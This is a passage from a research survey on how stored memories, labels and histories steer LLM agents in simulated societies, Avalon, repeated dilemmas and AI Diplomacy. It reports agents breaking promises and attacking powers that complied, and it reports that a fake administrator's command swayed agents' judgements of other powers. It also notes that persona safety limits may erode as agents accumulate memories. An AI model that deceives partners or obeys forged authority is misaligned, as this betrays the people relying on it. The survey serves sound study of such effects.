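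The result also depends on the model. In ten runs with Llama 4 Scout, no pair of agents formed a lasting tie in four or more runs, although chance alone would produce about two such pairs. Agents on Gemini 3.8 Flash kept up lasting contact with an average of 39 of 49 possible partners, so they could show little preference for any one of them. Alisch and colleagues expect wider networks in worlds where agents share a task, since an agent with nothing to do loses little by dropping a contact.

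The researchers identified these pairs from contact records, not from what the agents called each other. A lasting pair could be friends, rivals or agents that kept answering each other's notifications.

### What the first exchange predicted

Agents with similar personalities were not more likely to form lasting pairs. Similarity on the questionnaires did not predict lasting pairs, and similarity between the persona texts showed only a weak trend.

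The emotions and traits that agents expressed when they first met were more informative. The researchers had two other models process the agents' messages and measured how far those models' activations pointed in directions associated with 11 emotions and 241 traits. The trait directions came from Lu and colleagues' work on the assistant axis. For each pair, they checked whether the two agents differed from the group average in the same way, and whether both differed from it strongly.

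When both conditions held, brief contact became lasting at 1.24 times the usual rate for emotions and 1.30 times the usual rate for traits. The usual rate was 4.2% an hour, so the rate for these pairs was a little over 5%. For pairs whose expression pointed in different directions, the rate was as low as 0.59 times the usual one.

These effects are modest and add little to predictions based on simpler measures of activity. The researchers trained statistical models on nine runs and tested them on the tenth, using a score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Expression at first contact scored 0.65, compared with 0.55 for persona similarity. The score was 0.75 for a model that used how much the two agents talked in that first window, how evenly they replied, and how active each had been before. Adding expression to that model barely improved it. Similar moods might lead agents to talk more,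 or a lively exchange might produce similar moods. In the ten Llama 4 Scout runs, there was no link between expression and lasting pairs.

Another measurement suggests why stored text matters over longer periods. Departures from an agent's own average tone helped predict what it would do next, but their predictive strength halved every 1 to 1.5 hours. If Bram's irritation with Ada fades as quickly, it won't affect a vote two days later unless something, such as a stored memory, brings it back.

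### Moving an authoritarian's memory

For the transplants, the researchers ran a separate world with a 51st agent whose persona was strongly authoritarian. This agent was a convenient donor because its test results were so far outside the other agents' range that any movement toward them would be easy to detect.

The researchers then swapped memories between frozen copies of the agents. Copies of twenty ordinary agents kept their personas but received the authoritarian agent's memory. The authoritarian agent kept its persona but received each ordinary agent's memory in turn. Each copy did 40 tasks, which produced 105 scores. The researchers combined the scores into a distance, where 0 is the center of the ordinary population and 1 is the farthest point that the unmodified authoritarian agent reached. They repeated this at up to ten checkpoints, excluding the start, when every memory was empty.

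| Persona | Memory | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.187 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 0.604 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 0.567 |
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | 0.898 |

Alisch and colleagues describe both kinds of transplant as moving the recipient about 60% of the way toward its donor. Measured from the ordinary agents' average of 0.187, transplanting the authoritarian memory closed 59% of the gap, and transplanting the authoritarian persona closed 53%. Memory had the larger effect in 15 of the 20 pairs, but the average difference was only 0.037 on the scale, and the first pair they tested showed no clear difference. The results suggest that memory and persona were about equally powerful here, with a slight advantage for memory.

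The distance scale shows how far an agent is from the center but not in which direction, so two agents could both score 0.6 and behave quite differently. The researchers also plotted the agents on the two directions in which their scores varied most, and the transplanted agents appeared between the ordinary population and the authoritarian agent. This makes it more likely that the recipients moved toward the donor rather than just becoming unusual.

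This is stronger evidence than the order of events in a simulated town, because the researchers chose which memory each persona received. An ordinary agent had the same persona, model and tasks before and after the transplant, so the memory caused the change in its test results. Stored memory can therefore change how an agent behaves on tests, at least with this model and this donor.

The swap does not separate the effect of what happened to the authoritarian agent from the effect of how that agent wrote about it. The agent's persona shaped which events it saved and how it described them, so the transplanted memory carried part of the persona. All 20 pairs also used this same donor, and one with a milder persona might have changed its recipients' behavior much less. The researchers acknowledge that whether persona or memory has more influence could depend on the donor.

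### Restarting the world with swapped agents

Test answers may not match behavior, so the researchers also restarted the authoritarian agent's world from its final state. In one restart, they changed nothing. In another, an ordinary agent kept its own persona but had the authoritarian agent's memory and conversation history. In a third, the authoritarian agent had the ordinary agent's memory and history. Each restart ran for 24 hours, with the other 49 agents unchanged.

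The table shows what the two agents did. The last two columns give how similar the wording of each agent's narration (the text it wrote before acting) is to that of the two unmodified agents. A score of 0 means no words in common, and higher scores mean more similar wording.

| Memory and history | Persona | Actions | Items read | Similarity to authoritarian agent | Similarity to ordinary agent |
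|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | 0 | 0 | – | 0.01 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 49 | 52 | 0.01 | – |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 4 | 9 | 0.06 | 0.22 |

Both swapped agents wrote more like the agent whose memory and history they carried than like their former selves. This was true on every turn after the swap, 45 out of 45 for one agent and 43 out of 43 for the other.

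The evidence from their actions is less clear. The authoritarian agent had fallen silent before the original run ended, so an ordinary agent given its memory and history did nothing. A long record of inactivity might make almost any agent inactive. When the authoritarian agent was given the ordinary agent's memory and history, it became active again, but took only four actions compared with the ordinary agent's 49. Nothing here resembles escalation, since the agent with the most extreme persona had stopped taking part in the society.

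A second swap involved two active agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn, who belonged to different lasting pairs. Leonard's regular partner was Mary. When given Leonard's memory and history, the agent with Jacquelynn's persona sent 1,148 messages directed at other agents, compared with 53 when unmodified. It sent 37% of the 1,148 to Leonard's former partners and 10% to Jacquelynn's, who had previously received all of its directed messages.

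Mary's behavior changed too, although nobody had edited her memory. In the unmodified restart, she sent Leonard 574 messages. After the swap, she sent 30 to the agent with his memory and none to the agent with his persona, so the relationship had partly moved with the memory and history.

Leonard's attention to Mary did not move completely with his memory, because part of its cause was stored elsewhere. His account still followed Mary's on the public feed, so her posts kept reaching the agent with his persona after the swap. That agent sent her 272 messages, but privately, in Jacquelynn's style, instead of in public posts, as Leonard usually did. Similarly, if Bram deleted every mention of Ada from memory, Bram could still see Ada's posts every day through a list of followed accounts.

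The researchers summarized these swaps, and two more in which Leonard and Jacquelynn exchanged only their personas, with an index of how far each agent moved toward its donor:

index = (swapped agent − own control) / (donor's control − own control)

The controls are the same agents in the unmodified restart. If an agent normally takes 10 actions, its donor takes 50, and the agent takes 40 after the swap, the index is (40 − 10)/(50 − 10), or 0.75. A negative index means the agent's behavior moved away from its donor's.

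| Behavior | Memory and history swapped | Persona swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Private or public messages | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Narration | 0.59 | −0.9 |
| Expressed traits | 0.53 | −0.05 |
| Number of actions | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Amount of reading | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Memory and history influenced how agents communicated and what they wrote before acting much more than the persona did. The persona influenced how active they were as much as memory and history did. These averages come from only four agents with swapped memories and histories and two with swapped personas. One agent sent messages at a rate far beyond its donor's, with an index of 4.7. The researchers ran each version only once, so the figures don't show how much two unmodified restarts would differ by chance.

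Even so, the live results suggest that testing an agent only before deployment may not be enough. Alisch and colleagues point out that a safety constraint in an agent's persona may hold at first and weaken once the agent has written enough memories of its own.

### Why a whole memory is not a label

A transplanted memory contains events, opinions, names, plans and a style of writing. The authoritarian agent's memory may have included a sentence such as "I am the leader here," but the researchers moved everything together, so the experiment doesn't establish how much of the 59% shift, if any, that sentence caused.

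The live restarts changed even more at once, because they moved the conversation history as well as the memory. History can pass on habits without any separate memory, so an agent may continue a pattern that no stored statement describes. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) let one model begin a series of tasks and another finish it. When a larger Qwen model took over a shopping task from a smaller one, it received a record of the smaller model's work. It then mentioned budgets and checked its choices almost as rarely as the smaller model had. Summarizing the record reduced this copying.

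Kuroki, Tian and colleagues (2025) also moved whole memories in an earlier experiment, reported in *Reimagining Agent-based Modeling with Large Language Model Agents via Shachi*. They took GPT-4o-mini agents out of a simulated social network or a simulated economy and tested them for cognitive biases. Agents with memories of the social network favored their own group more than agents with fresh memories did. Agents with memories of the economy became more attached to things they owned. The researchers repeated the experiment three times. Because they too compared a full memory with an empty one, they could not identify which entries were responsible.

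*ConMem* (2026) tests a smaller change by comparing a model's answers with and without access to one memory, keeping everything else the same. It withholds the earlier conversation in both cases to isolate the memory's direct effect. For Bram, this would show how "Ada is my rival" affects his answers on its own, but not whether it has any further effect when the lost vote is also in the prompt.

### A test that isolates one label

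A cleaner test would start with a copy of Bram frozen just after Bram saved the label, because deleting the label a week later would leave behind the votes the label had already influenced. The researcher would make several versions of that copy that differ in one sentence.

| Sentence in Bram's memory | What the version helps to check |
|---|---|
| "Ada is my rival." | The original label |
| "Ada is a council member." | Whether mentioning Ada is enough |
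| "Ada and I compete with each other." | Whether the exact wording matters |
| "Ada is my partner." | Whether a friendly label has the opposite effect |
| "Cleo is my rival." | Whether the word makes Bram hostile to everyone |

Rewording should be tested separately because small changes in wording can have large effects. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better by cooperating. Two GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time with a plainly worded persona and 23.0% of the time with a more descriptive version of the same persona. The largest such difference for a DeepSeek model was 7.7 percentage points. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) cites an experiment in which people's cooperation in this game also depended on whether the game's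 name suggested a community or a market.

Every version of Bram would then face the same decision, which should require Bram to give something up. Chen (2026) shows why in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*. Eight agents, split into two groups with arbitrary names, spent ten rounds dividing points among one another. Each agent then made test decisions with the group names shown or hidden, and with the record of earlier rounds included or left out.

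When GPT-4.1 mini lost nothing by giving points away, names alone led it to give its own group 6.23 more points out of 10. When it could keep points for itself, that effect fell to 1.84, while the effect of the record rose from 0.42 to 3.77. For most of the 15 OpenAI models, a name alone added about 2 points when the model could keep points for itself, and for 11 of them the record added roughly 3.5 to 8. A model may act out a label when it has nothing to lose, but mostly ignore the label when following it means giving up points. The test should therefore give Bram ten credits to keep or share with Ada instead of asking how it feels toward Ada.

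The test also needs different histories. In one, Ada voted against the library, as in the original. In another, Ada supported it. The effect of the label within each history is

label effect = average gift with the neutral sentence − average gift with "rival"

If the effect is large when the history is missing and close to zero when the hostile vote is present, the label mostly repeats information the model already gets from the vote. If the effect remains large when Ada has been helpful, the label can override the evidence. Chen found signs of both patterns. With group names hidden, 11 of the 15 models favored a generous outsider over a stingy member of their own group. When the names were shown, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o went back to slightly favoring their own group.

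Those results don't predict how the word "rival" would affect behavior, because arbitrary group names have little meaning of their own. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) tested the more meaningful titles "king" and "peasant". Replacing them with neutral names did not meaningfully change behavior in two models when the rules stayed the same. Changing the agents' powers had a much clearer effect. A shared resource lasted an average of 8.2 rounds out of 12 when the dominant agent had a limit on what it could take, and 4.5 rounds when it had none. But the experimenter, not the agents, chose both the titles and the powers.

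To test whether self-assignment matters, a researcher could add "Ada is my rival" to copies of agents that never wrote it and compare them with agents that did. The model's input doesn't show who wrote a stored sentence, so any difference in the label's effect would come from the surrounding memories, which led some agents to write the label and others not to. If the label affects only the agents that wrote it, it may work by reinforcing a view that the rest of their memory already supports.

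A researcher would need to repeat each decision many times. Suppose Bram votes for Ada's proposals 50% of the time with the neutral sentence and 40% of the time with "rival." An 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level would require about 385 votes per version. If the label reduced support to 20%, about 36 votes per version would be enough. Even hundreds of votes from one copy of Bram would show only how Bram responds, so the test should also include agents from many separate runs. Chen similarly treats each society, not each agent, as one observation.

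The researcher should also record how likely the model was to choose each option, since a label might shift the odds without changing the choice. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), researchers edited a statement in an agent's reasoning about whether a file was locked, and made a harmless edit as a control. The real edit made a command to move the file more likely. In one model, its effect was 28% as large as that of swapping the entire reasoning, and in another it was 23%. Yet the edit almost never changed whether the agent chose a command that moved the file. A similar comparison for Bram would show what share of a full memory transplant's effect comes from one sentence.

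The researcher could test for escalation by restarting the whole council from the original and neutral versions, perhaps ten times each, and counting hostile acts over the following days. Akkil and colleagues' Emergence World would suit this test because a researcher could change one entry in its relationship records without changing the memories of events. Any copies of that entry in diaries or summaries would need the same edit.

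The test should also cover several models. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) told agents what percentage similar another agent was to them, and found that the effect on cooperation differed drastically among nine models. A model can also look unaffected in one setting and respond strongly in another. In Chen's live games, GPT-6 Astra split its points evenly in 590 of 592 replies. But when the record showed each group favoring its own members, Astra gave its own group 5.6 points more than the other. Even if "rival" had no effect on a council of Astra agents with a peaceful history, it could still affect them after a week of hostile votes.

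## Reputations carried from game to game in Avalon and repeated dilemmas

Games are useful for studying stored judgments because every round ends in a choice that researchers can count, such as whom to put on a team or whether to betray a partner. Researchers can also use games to study the word "rival" separately from the record of votes behind it, although Bram's memory holds both together.

### Fifty games with the same five players

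Avalon is a party game in which a minority of players secretly tries to sabotage a series of missions. In the five-player version, two players draw evil roles and three draw good ones. For each mission, a leader proposes a team, everyone discusses it and votes, and the members of an approved team secretly choose success or failure. Good members must choose success, and the mission fails if anyone chooses failure. The good side needs to succeed in three of the five missions. Even then, it loses if the evil side identifies Merlin, a good player who knows from the start who is evil.

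In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026), agents named Alice, Bob, Charlie, Diana and Eve played 50 games in a row. All five ran on GPT-5.1 with low reasoning effort. The software dealt new roles at random for each game and revealed them at the end. Each agent then wrote an assessment of its own play and a short observation about each of the others. In the next game, its prompt included its last three self-assessments and the observations it had accumulated.

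"Good," "evil" and "Merlin" were assigned roles that lasted for one game. The agents chose what to write in their observations, but the prompt required one about every other player. Most of the words Ellawela studied describe a style of play, so they are looser labels than "rival" or "leader."

### Which words stuck to which players

Ellawela counted how often 15 chosen words appeared in the reflections. "Subtle" appeared 38 times for Charlie, 35 for Diana, 28 for Bob and 25 for Eve, but only nine times for Alice, whose most common word was "straightforward." Ellawela concludes that Charlie had a consistent reputation. But four agents described Charlie after each of 50 games, so "subtle" appeared in at most 19% of the 200 descriptions. The gap between Charlie and Bob could be due to chance, though chance is a much weaker explanation for the gap between Charlie and Alice.

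The words also depended on the role that the game had dealt. Ellawela published the breakdown for three players.

| Player | "Straightforward" when good | "Straightforward" when evil | "Subtle" when good | "Subtle" when evil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 28 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Bob | 27 | 0 | 12 | 16 |
| Eve | 16 | 1 | 9 | 16 |

With two evil roles among five players, each player would be evil in about 20 of the 50 games. Bob was therefore called "subtle" about 0.8 times per evil game and 0.4 times per good one. Alice shows no such pattern, though all three players were almost never called "straightforward" when evil.

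The agents wrote these descriptions after learning who had been evil, which weakens them as evidence of insight. An agent that has just discovered Bob's sabotage has a reason to call his earlier remarks subtle, even if they were no different from his remarks in other games. The breakdown also leaves out Charlie and Diana, the two players with the most mentions of "subtle." If they happened to draw more evil roles than the others, that alone could have produced their reputations. All five agents ran on the same model, so any lasting difference between Charlie and Alice had to come from their names, turn order, the roles they drew, chance, or what the others had already written about them.

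### What the reputations changed

Agents used their memories when they argued about teams. Before the third game's opening mission, Bob favored Alice and Diana because both "tend to play pretty straightforwardly early," a judgment based on two games. Ellawela found 105 references of this kind by searching the discussions for phrases such as "last game" and "usually." Fifty games contain at least 750 discussion messages, so at most about 14% of messages included one. Some of the phrases could equally refer to an earlier mission in the same game.

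To check whether reputation affected who got onto teams, Ellawela counted positive words such as "trustworthy" and "reliable" over the first 20 games. Alice had 76, Diana 63, Charlie 49, Bob 42 and Eve 29. Over the remaining 30 games, Alice and Diana together held 150 places on approved teams, 45.6% more than the 103 held by Bob and Eve. This was about 2.5 places per player per game compared with 1.7. The difference was still 38% after Ellawela excluded the times when leaders picked themselves.

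Ellawela rightly describes this as a correlation. The comparison involves two pairs of players in one sequence of games, and nobody edited an observation to see whether the leader would pick a different team. Alice also came first in the list of names, which alone might have earned her a few places on teams. Being on a team can also build a reputation, since the others may praise a good player after a successful mission. Alice and Diana may have had more praise by game 20 partly because leaders had favored them since game three.

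In a separate set of games, a weak test of memory as a whole, Ellawela ran 60 games with memory and 60 without, each with five to ten players. The evil side won 40 of the games with memory and 48 of those without. Memory may have helped the good players, but a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten even if memory had no effect.

Players can also build trust deliberately to exploit it later. In nine of 12 games at medium or high reasoning effort, evil players let early missions succeed before sabotaging later ones. They did so in 27 of 76 comparable games at low effort, but in none of the six that came from the same experiment as the higher-effort games. Sabotage was part of their assigned role, so waiting for a better moment was strategy rather than escalation.

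### Four dilemmas and a growing list of past moves

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that saw only a list of everyone's past moves, without labels or reflections. The researchers set the length of that list at 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds and measured how often the agents cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other games.

- In the public goods game, three players choose whether to pay into a pool that grows and then returns equal shares to everyone, including those who paid nothing.
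- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a price. Both receive the lower price, with a bonus for the player who named it and a penalty for the other, so each is tempted to go slightly lower.
- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest with the other, who decides whether to share the returns.

Two or three copies of the same model played each game for up to 500 rounds. The prompt gave the chance of another round as 99% and included instructions for each copy to maximize its long-term total and reason step by step before each move. The table shows the percentage of cooperative moves with two rounds visible and with 80.

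| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 100 → 100 | 74 → 53 | 70 → 35 | 51 → 10 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92 → 21 | 44 → 5 | 42 → 3 | 29 → 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 → 100 | 75 → 4 | 93 → 13 | 93 → 7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 51 → 7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 100 → 100 | 83 → 46 | 99 → 100 | 45 → 2 |
| Mistral 7B | 97 → 85 | 75 → 50 | 25 → 17 | 38 → 35 |
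| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 100 → 100 | 99 → 98 | 89 → 8 | 98 → 98 |

Liu and colleagues classify 18 of the 28 combinations as "cursed," meaning that cooperation declined as the list grew. The declines ranged from three percentage points for Mistral to 85 for GPT-OSS-120B, both in the trust game. Every model's cooperation declined in at least one of the four games. Results varied between the three runs of each combination, especially in the Traveler's Dilemma, so the individual percentages are rough.

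However, the agents needed some history to cooperate. With no past moves visible, most models almost never cooperated in the public goods and trust games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Gemma cooperated in 3% of rounds when it saw no history and in 100% when it saw a single past round. A short record let the agents return a partner's cooperation, but a long one often stopped them from cooperating again after a betrayal.

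### Why longer histories hurt, and what helped

Liu and colleagues' explanation begins with an occasional stray betrayal, after which the other player retaliates. Both moves stay in the prompt for as many rounds as the list covers, and the model continues the pattern. If the list covers two rounds, the quarrel is gone from the prompt by the third round unless someone adds to it. If the list covers 80, the quarrel stays for 80 rounds, and each new retaliation extends it.

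The models' written reasoning also changed. With 80 rounds visible, the ratio of forward-looking terms to more defensive or backward-looking ones was 0.504 in the combinations that stayed cooperative and 0.340 in the others. Words such as "betray" and "risk" were about as frequent as with short histories, but words such as "trust" became rarer, falling by 57% in GPT-OSS-20B. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models lost sight of future benefits rather than becoming more suspicious. Word counts alone can't show that, because a model about to defect for any reason has less cause to write about trust.

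Liu and colleagues therefore tried to change the reasoning directly by fine-tuning Mistral on forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. They chose examples by their language, not by the move that followed. With 80 rounds visible, Mistral's cooperation rose to between 96% and 100% in all four games, including the three it had not trained on. But 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so Mistral may have learned to cooperate as well as to plan ahead. They acknowledge that their method reduces this problem without removing it. A model that cooperates in every round could also be easy to exploit.

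The most informative test for stored labels changed the contents of the memory but kept its length the same. In the trust game, Liu and colleagues replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, but it recovered less when they left in more real rounds. The agents were therefore responding mainly to what the record contained, whether or not it was true, rather than to the length of the prompt.

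Removing the step-by-step reasoning also helped in many cases. In the most extreme example, with 80 past rounds visible, Llama 3.3 cooperated in every round of the trust game without reasoning and in 7% of rounds with it. Removing reasoning sometimes lowered payoffs instead. In the public goods game, Gemma earned 1.29 per round with reasoning and 1.00 without it, which is the payoff when nobody contributes. Liu and colleagues left summaries and selective forgetting to future work, so they did not test what happens when an agent replaces its 80 rounds with one sentence about its partner.

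These are fairly small models with downloadable weights, and stronger ones may respond differently. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and others in the same four dilemmas. In single games with no history, the newer models nearly always defected. Repeated play with the same partner raised the average payoff from 7% to 59% of the way between universal defection and full cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, showing the models the last two, three or four rounds made little difference to the results. This is consistent with the flat stretch at the start of many of Liu and colleagues' results, but it isn't evidence about what happens at 80 rounds.

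### The graded record in AI Diplomacy

In June 2025 the media company Every launched *AI Diplomacy*, in which agents keep a record of moves and an explicit label for each opponent. It adapts the board game Diplomacy, in which seven powers fight over the Europe of 1901. The powers exchange messages, then secretly submit orders for their armies and fleets, which take effect at the same time. A power wins by holding 18 of the 34 supply centers. The game involves no luck. A successful attack often needs another power's support, so players must make promises they may later want to break.

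The first version of AI Diplomacy gave the models so much data about the board that they could not form a strategy. The developers rewrote the data as plain text and asked what else a human player would keep in mind. They added relationships to track trustworthiness, along with private diaries (Duffy, 2025, *How We Made AI Diplomacy Work*).

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) publish their prompts in *Democratizing Diplomacy*. Each power grades every other power as enemy (−2), unfriendly (−1), neutral (0), friendly (1) or ally (2). After the negotiations, the model receives the messages, the board, its goals, a summary of its diary and its current grades. It then summarizes what the powers agreed and what it intends to do, and updates the grades. The model is told that it "will not see the full negotiation log" when it gives its orders, so it has to record whatever it will need. The prompt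 for those orders includes the grades, goals, recent diary entries and history of earlier moves.

Each agent is assigned a country, but it chooses the labels "enemy" and "ally" from a fixed list. After each negotiation, the software prompts the agent to update its labels, and the agent can change a label or copy the old one. Most labels began as neutral. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) show in the conference version of the same paper that the labels moved toward the two extremes by the end of the game.

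### Did the grades affect attacks or betrayals?

Nobody has directly measured whether models betray powers they graded as "enemies" more often than "allies." Duffy and colleagues counted broken promises in eight games for each of four models, using one copy of GPT-4o to identify the promises and another to judge whether the next orders kept them. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51.2%. The published figures group the broken promises by type of promise, not by how the promise-breaker graded the other power.

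Some broken promises may also have been mistakes. Models broke between 66% and 76% of their promises to support another power's units, but support orders are among the hardest to write correctly. The judge counted a failure to act as a betrayal, so a model that meant to help but gave an invalid order would be judged to have betrayed the other power.

For three of the four models, powers with worse average relationship grades sent more aggressive messages, with correlations between −0.75 and −0.93. Both the grades and the messages may reflect the state of the board. As powers gained supply centers, they graded the others more harshly, while the others' opinions of them stayed closer to neutral. A growing power has to take territory from others, so "enemy" may often have meant little more than "next target." Qwen3's messages became more aggressive as games went on, while those of Gemini 2.5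 Flash and Mistral Small stayed mild, which suggests that using five grades and a diary isn't enough to make every model more hostile.

One result hints that friendly labels might restrain attacks. OpenAI's o3 stayed on good terms with other powers even when it had a large army, and Duffy and colleagues suspected it was reluctant to take its allies' territory. When they compared it with Kimi K2, the two models scored about the same in games with negotiation, but o3 scored 3.1 points higher in games without it, a statistically significant difference. However, turning off negotiation also removes the promises, the messages and most of the reasons for changing a grade, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the word "ally."

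In another experiment, the other six powers all began with Turkey labeled an enemy, and Turkey had one round of negotiation to change their minds. Appeals to reason, empathy and fairness had little success. Lies worked 11% of the time, and a fake administrator's command, the most effective method, worked 31% of the time. All six powers ran on Mistral Small, so other models may be harder or easier to persuade. The result shows that an agent can keep an "enemy" label despite argument, yet change it in response to a message containing no evidence about Turkey's conduct. Again, the researchers measured the label, not the orders that followed.

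In one case from their logs, Kimi K2, playing France, demanded that Italy withdraw its armies and threatened war if it refused. Italy complied, but France invaded anyway. In its diary, France explained the attack by the position of its units and made no complaint about Italy.

The project's software can replay a single moment of a game many times, so it could be used to test whether the grades affect behavior. Duffy and colleagues put the cost of 120 repetitions at under $10. A researcher could freeze the game after negotiations, change one grade from "enemy" to "neutral," leave the summary and board unchanged, and count attacks on that power.

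### Does a short label steer choices more than the record?

This question can't be answered from these three projects, because Ellawela's agents carried descriptions from earlier games without a full log of the moves, Liu and colleagues' agents had a log without descriptions, and the Diplomacy agents had both. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) adds that studies of games have encoded past play in ad hoc ways, from tables to chat transcripts, which makes their results hard to compare.

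Chen's experiment is the closest evidence. When generosity meant giving something up, the record of earlier rounds usually changed the models' choices more than group names did. But those names were arbitrary, so the result may not hold for a label like "enemy", which already has a meaning.

Leaving out information can also change behavior, even when no label is added. Tewolde and colleagues ran a version of their games in which partners changed every round and each player could look up a new partner's past. Payoffs got 32% of the way to full cooperation when the lookup showed only the partner's own recent games, and 23% when it also showed the history of that partner's earlier partners. The margins of error overlap, but the fuller record didn't help. In Diplomacy, Duffy and colleagues found that a small model gave more successful orders when they removed the history of past orders from its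 prompt, because those orders had tended to influence it.

A compact record can also make a model's choices very rigid. In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* (Chu, Joseph and colleagues, 2026), six agents answered questions together. Two held useful passages and four held irrelevant ones, and each agent chose whose answer to read before revising its own. In one condition, the model saw numbers about each candidate, including how often it had consulted that candidate and how much this had helped. Gemma 4 31B agents then went back to the same candidate nearly every time, scoring 0.03 on a measure of variety that runs from 0 for a single repeated choice to 1.79 for an even spread.

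Gemma's rigid answers were only slightly better than random choices, and those of Qwen3 32B, which also varied little, were worse. The experiment shows that a summary can dominate a model's choice, but because no condition gave the models the full history behind the numbers, it does not show that a summary dominates more than that history would.

Either result is plausible in Bram's case. Suppose Ada has voted on 80 of Bram's motions and opposed one. The full record contains 79 favorable votes, which a model could weigh against the single hostile one, while the label "Ada is my rival" omits the proportion. But if Ada opposed 40 motions, the full record repeats the hostility 40 times, and Liu and colleagues' results suggest that such repetition can be worse than a brief summary. Whether the label or the record has more influence may depend on how much of the record is hostile and whether the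 record is still in the prompt.

### When a judgment outlasts its evidence

An agent can reasonably expect betrayal from a partner that keeps betraying it. Much of the breakdown of cooperation in Liu and colleagues' games was probably justified, because both copies of the model really were defecting and each had good reason to be cautious of the other. The invented cooperative records improved the outcome by making the agents' beliefs less accurate, so a harmful pattern doesn't prove that an agent's judgment was out of date.

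Their games that mixed agents with long and short memories are better evidence of a judgment that lasted too long. In the trust game, a Llama 4 Scout agent with a memory of 80 rounds cooperated 28 percentage points less than its partner, which had a memory of two. The long-memory agent was apparently still responding to old betrayals after its partner had become more willing to cooperate. In the public goods game, a GPT-OSS-20B agent with a short memory cooperated 33 points more than the two long-memory agents playing with it.

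Even so, a label can outlast the raw history behind it. If the prompt shows the last 80 rounds, a betrayal in round one drops out after round 81. A label such as "Ada is my rival" stays until the agent rewrites it, the software deletes it or searches stop finding it. AI Diplomacy's regular updates let the model correct an old grade, but the update prompt also includes that grade.

Fair and unfair uses of the past are especially easy to tell apart in Avalon, because players get new roles every game. To a good player, two of the other four players are evil, so before anyone speaks the chance that Alice is evil is 50%, however trustworthy she has been before. Remembering how Alice behaves when she is evil could still help if she behaves that way again, but putting her on the first team because she was good in earlier games is a mistake. By game 35, some agents had noticed this. Bob warned that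 "anchoring off past games can be a trap," and Eve suggested a new pair instead of the usual trusted one.

Chu and colleagues used an algorithm to record which agents had been worth consulting over 40 questions, then reused that record for 40 more. With two models, agents with the saved record consulted other agents that held useful passages 4 to 5 percentage points more often, but the researchers detected no gain in accuracy. In a further study with Qwen3.5 9B, they tested outdated judgments by giving the useful passages to agents that had previously held irrelevant ones. Agents with the old record then scored 1.5 points lower on accuracy than agents that started without one, and consulted themselves more often.

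That drop came from an exploratory comparison. The main test measured whether the saved record did more harm when the passages moved than when they stayed put. The difference was 1.38 points in the expected direction, but the uncertainty was large enough to include no effect. The algorithm used saved numbers to choose whom to consult, so no model read a word such as "reliable." The algorithm also kept learning during the later questions, which gave it a chance to recover.

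In a similar test for Bram, Ada would oppose several motions and then support every later one. One copy of Bram would keep the full voting record, another only "Ada is my rival," and a third both. The researcher would count how many supportive votes Ada cast before each copy began to support Ada in return. If the copies with the label took longer than the copy with only the record, the label would have kept influencing Bram after Ada's votes had stopped supporting it.

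## Whether an earlier choice or role makes models escalate

Bram may keep opposing Ada because the voting record shows hostility, or because he has already called her a rival and acted on it. The second possibility resembles escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a failing course of action because one chose it earlier. An agent that sets more fires every day is escalating, but it shows escalation of commitment only if its earlier decision is part of the reason.

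Suppose Bram persuades the council to build a library, saves the sentence "I am the library's champion" to memory, and then learns that hardly anyone visits. If he votes to give the library more money, he may be defending his choice, or he may think longer opening hours would help. A researcher could compare him with an agent that sees the same visitor numbers but inherited the library.

### The investment experiment

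The organizational researcher Barry Staw made this kind of comparison with people in 1976. Participants played a financial executive who put $10 million of research money into one of a company's two divisions. They then learned how that division had performed over the next five years, and split another $20 million between the two. Other participants inherited the first decision from a predecessor. The test can be written as a subtraction:

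responsibility effect = money for the failing division after one's own choice − money for it after a predecessor's choice

Staw found a positive effect. People gave the most to the original division when they had chosen it themselves and it had done badly.

Later research found similar behavior in large projects such as the Sydney Opera House, but Staw's result is a weak benchmark. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists two attempts to repeat the experiment under the entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy*. One failed and the other had mixed results.

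### One model in four positions

In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) adapted the experiment for o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025. They ran 6,500 trials in which the model was an investor, an adviser, one of a pair of agents, or a manager under personal pressure. Every condition assigned the model a role in the company, but only the manager's role included a long attachment to the failing division.

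| Position | Trials | Result when the original division did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Investor who made the first choice | 1,000 | Gave it $4.65 million of $20 million |
| New investor who inherited the choice | 1,000 | Gave it $5.18 million of $20 million |
| Adviser to a vice president | 2,000 | Never backed a plan to reinvest in it |
| Vice president with an assistant | 249 | Escalated in 46.2% of trials |
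| Two equal partners | 251 | Escalated in 99.2% of trials |
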